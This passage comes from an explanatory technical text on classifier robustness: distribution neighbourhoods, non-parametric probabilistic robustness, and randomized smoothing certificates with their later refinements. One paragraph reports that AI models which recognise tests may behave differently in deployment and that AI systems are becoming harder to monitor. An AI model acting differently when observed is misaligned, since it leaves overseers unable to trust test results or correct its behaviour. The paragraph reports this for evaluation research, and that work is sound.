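This neighbourhood excludes conditions that never occurred in the test. If the test included no foggy days, fog has probability zero under P, and twenty times zero is still zero. A neighbourhood based on total variation distance can include fog. With a distance of 0.05, the opponent can turn 5% of all days from dry to foggy, and if the camera misreads every sign in fog, the error rate rises from 2% to 7%. Another common choice, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability has to move, so it suits gradual changes such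 as slightly hazier air.

### How large the neighbourhood should be

The amount of data can determine the size. Bai, Huang and Lam (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to the NASA Langley Uncertainty Quantification Challenge*, had to work out which values of some unknown constants were compatible with a limited set of observations. They accepted a value if it could produce an output distribution whose CDF stayed within η of the observed one at every point, where

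$$\eta = \frac{q}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Here n is the number of observations, and q comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution. For one measured quantity and 95% confidence, q is about 1.36. Bai and colleagues compared 12 quantities at once, which raises q to about 1.76. By their theorem, if the neighbourhood contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the accepted values include the true ones with at least 95% confidence.

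For rare failures, such a neighbourhood is very wide. Suppose 100 trials of a system all end with a positive safety margin. With q = 1.36, η is 0.136, so the neighbourhood includes distributions with a failure probability of 13.6%, whereas the direct upper limit from the same trials is 3%. Reducing η to 0.001 would take 1.8 million trials, but 3,000 trials without a failure give the same limit directly. Crespo and colleagues point out that small datasets require a large neighbourhood. The worst distribution in it may be very different from the true one, and a design that guards against that distribution will probably do worse in practice than other designs.

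One design method uses the data directly, without fitting a distribution. It searches for a design that works in the observed scenarios and in slightly altered copies of them, and it can leave out a few extreme scenarios to improve performance. An aircraft wing designed this way from 50 scenarios had no failures in a simulation with 10,000 samples. By the rule for tests with no failures, the wing's failure probability is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only under the distribution that produced those samples.

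Data can show how large η must be to allow for sampling error, but not for future change. All n observations come from the old conditions, and collecting more of them shrinks the neighbourhood even if conditions will be different next year. If the camera moves to a town where half the days are rainy, rain becomes five times as common and the error rate is 6%, compared with the 3% calculated for k = 2. Once the true distribution lies outside the neighbourhood, the guarantee puts no limit on the error rate.

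An engineer who can't justify planning for a particular size of shift can instead calculate how large a shift would make the system unacceptable. If the camera may misread at most 5% of signs, it stays within that limit as long as rain falls on no more than 40% of days, four times the share in the test. A buyer can compare that figure with local weather records, which is easier than judging whether an abstract distance is large enough.

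A model that recognises tests may behave differently in use, so its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave there. It could behave better or worse in use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, for example, describes models that respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Monitoring a model in use could reveal such differences, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

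### Searching for the worst noise

Researchers who measure probabilistic robustness usually assume uniform or normal noise, often without evidence that real disturbances look like that. Wang and colleagues propose non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR), which is the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set S of allowed noise distributions:

$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x,y) = \inf_{\omega\in S}\; P_{\varepsilon\sim\omega}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=y\big),$$

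where y is the correct label. NPPR is never higher than the probabilistic robustness for any single distribution in the set, and never lower than worst-case robustness (counted as 1 or 0). If the set contains every distribution within the limit, NPPR equals worst-case robustness, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on one harmful disturbance.

To estimate NPPR, Wang and colleagues model the noise as a mixture of normal distributions, generate it at low resolution, enlarge it to image size and squeeze it to fit within the limit. They train a small network, which controls the mixture, to produce noise that reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class as much as possible. They then measure how many predictions on test images stay correct.

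They tested four network designs on each of three datasets, with a limit of 16/255. Between 52% and 87% of initially correct predictions stayed correct under the learned noise, compared with 83% to 97% under uniform noise. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, they also varied the limit and what the noise could depend on:

| Noise or attack | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
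| Learned noise, same distribution for all images | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Learned noise, depends on the correct label | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| Learned noise, depends on the image | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| Learned noise, depends on both | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| PGD attack | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

A good score under uniform noise is therefore weak evidence about noise of an unknown kind. But the table also shows that the search missed the worst noise. Allowing the noise to depend on the image still permits the same distribution for all images, so it should never raise the value in the table. At 16/255, it raises the value by 11 points. Noise that may depend on both the image and the label has the same problem when compared with noise that depends only on the label. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate, but these figures contradict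 that.

NPPR is meant to be conservative, but a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, because any noise distribution the search finds gives a value at or above the true minimum. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture with a limited number of components may leave a gap. Allowing every possible distribution would remove that limit, but the true minimum would then be the 0% that AutoAttack found.

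It is better to choose the set of distributions based on the physical source of the noise. Heat in a sensor affects every photograph in much the same way, so 73% is the most relevant figure for heat noise at the largest limit. Noise that is stronger in dark areas would justify letting the distribution depend on the image. It is hard to think of a natural source of noise that depends on the correct label.

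### Making the noise part of the model

Randomised smoothing removes the uncertainty about the noise by having the model add it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved on two earlier, weaker guarantees and gave the method its standard form. It starts with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

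$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The earlier example shows why this helps. Its model takes a single number as input and goes wrong only when the disturbance is between 0.099 and 0.1. An attacker can make f wrong every time by moving the input to the middle of that interval. If g adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, only about 1.3% of the noisy copies land in the interval. If f is right everywhere else nearby, it classifies the other 98.7% correctly, so the majority vote is correct.

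The theorem turns vote shares into a distance. Suppose that, with noise around x, f chooses class A with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal CDF, and distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Since the other classes share what A leaves, one can always use p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. For comparison, a disturbance with a length of 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

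The proof considers what happens when an attacker moves the input by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies leave the region where f chooses A. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, the most copies leave if that region ends in a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the direction of δ then matters, so the problem has one dimension. In the example, the boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from x. A move of length 1.0 is two standard deviations, which leaves 0.33, and f still chooses A with probability Φ(0.33) = 0.63. In general,

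$$P\big(f(x+\delta+\varepsilon)=A\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

Every other classifier with the same p_A gives A at least this many votes, so the theorem applies to a network of any size or design. R is also the largest radius that vote shares alone can guarantee, because the classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond it. The guarantee needs no assumption about which disturbances occur in use, since the defender chooses the noise. It applies only to g, and f on its own remains as vulnerable as before.

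### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A that is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

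The second step uses new copies because the votes that picked the winning class would tend to overstate its share. If the candidate gets 99,100 of the 100,000 votes, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.99, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16. Even if the vote is unanimous, the lower limit is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to about 4.3σ.

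In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. However, g abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause this by finding a disturbance just inside the radius that makes the vote nearly even. Abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer is safe if a person can take over, but it could stop a fully automatic system.

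Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius, were:

| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

### Later improvements and remaining limits

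More noise allows a larger radius but hides details that the classifier needs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) found that the best σ varies a lot from image to image. Choosing σ separately for each image would break the original proof, because an attacker might move the input to where the model uses a different σ. The paper proved that the guarantee still holds if σ stays the same throughout the certified radius, and it uses a second smoothed model to choose σ and certify that it does. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

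On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy over earlier methods by a relative 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the relative gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Predictions take about 60% more computation than with a single σ.

Another improvement removes most of the noise before classification. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, estimates the noise in each copy and subtracts it, so an ordinary pretrained classifier can label the result. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, especially when σ is large. The researchers train the classifier on the noise that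 leaves the most confusing errors, and the paper reports record certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

This shift inside the model can't invalidate a certificate, because the theorem holds for any f. The shift only lowers the vote shares, which shrinks the radius. Cleaning the image in several steps doesn't necessarily help, since *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra steps add their own randomness and reduce accuracy on undisturbed images.

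*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the input, it reports a certified accuracy of 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These figures need more caution than sampled ones because a linear approximation can overestimate the network's votes, which sampling measures directly, and a certificate based on an overestimate can be false.

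*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by limiting how fast a network's outputs can change with its input. If the correct class leads by 2 and that lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, no disturbance shorter than 0.5 can change the answer. The method works for networks with billions of parameters, and its certificates hold with certainty. *LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance requires many more noisy copies.

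A randomized smoothing certificate can be made much less likely to be false with little loss of radius. If 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies of an input receive the same label, reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius by only about 1%, with no extra copies. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depends on the chance of error allowed. Computation is a more serious drawback, since each certificate needs at least thousands of runs of the network.

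*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a task with real opponents. It attacked a smoothed detector with examples designed to fool a different model. The share of classifications that withstood the attack was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified accuracy, and the paper concludes that its certificates, each based on 200 noisy copies, are conservative. But part of the gap is probably there because such an attack is weaker than one aimed at the detector itself. The share that withstood the attack also excludes cases that the detector got wrong from the start, which certified accuracy normally counts as failures.

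A real attacker also doesn't have to stay within the certified radius. A sticker on a road sign that changes 100 pixels by 100 brightness levels each creates a disturbance of length 3.9, more than three times the radius of 1.16. A driver would still read the sign easily.
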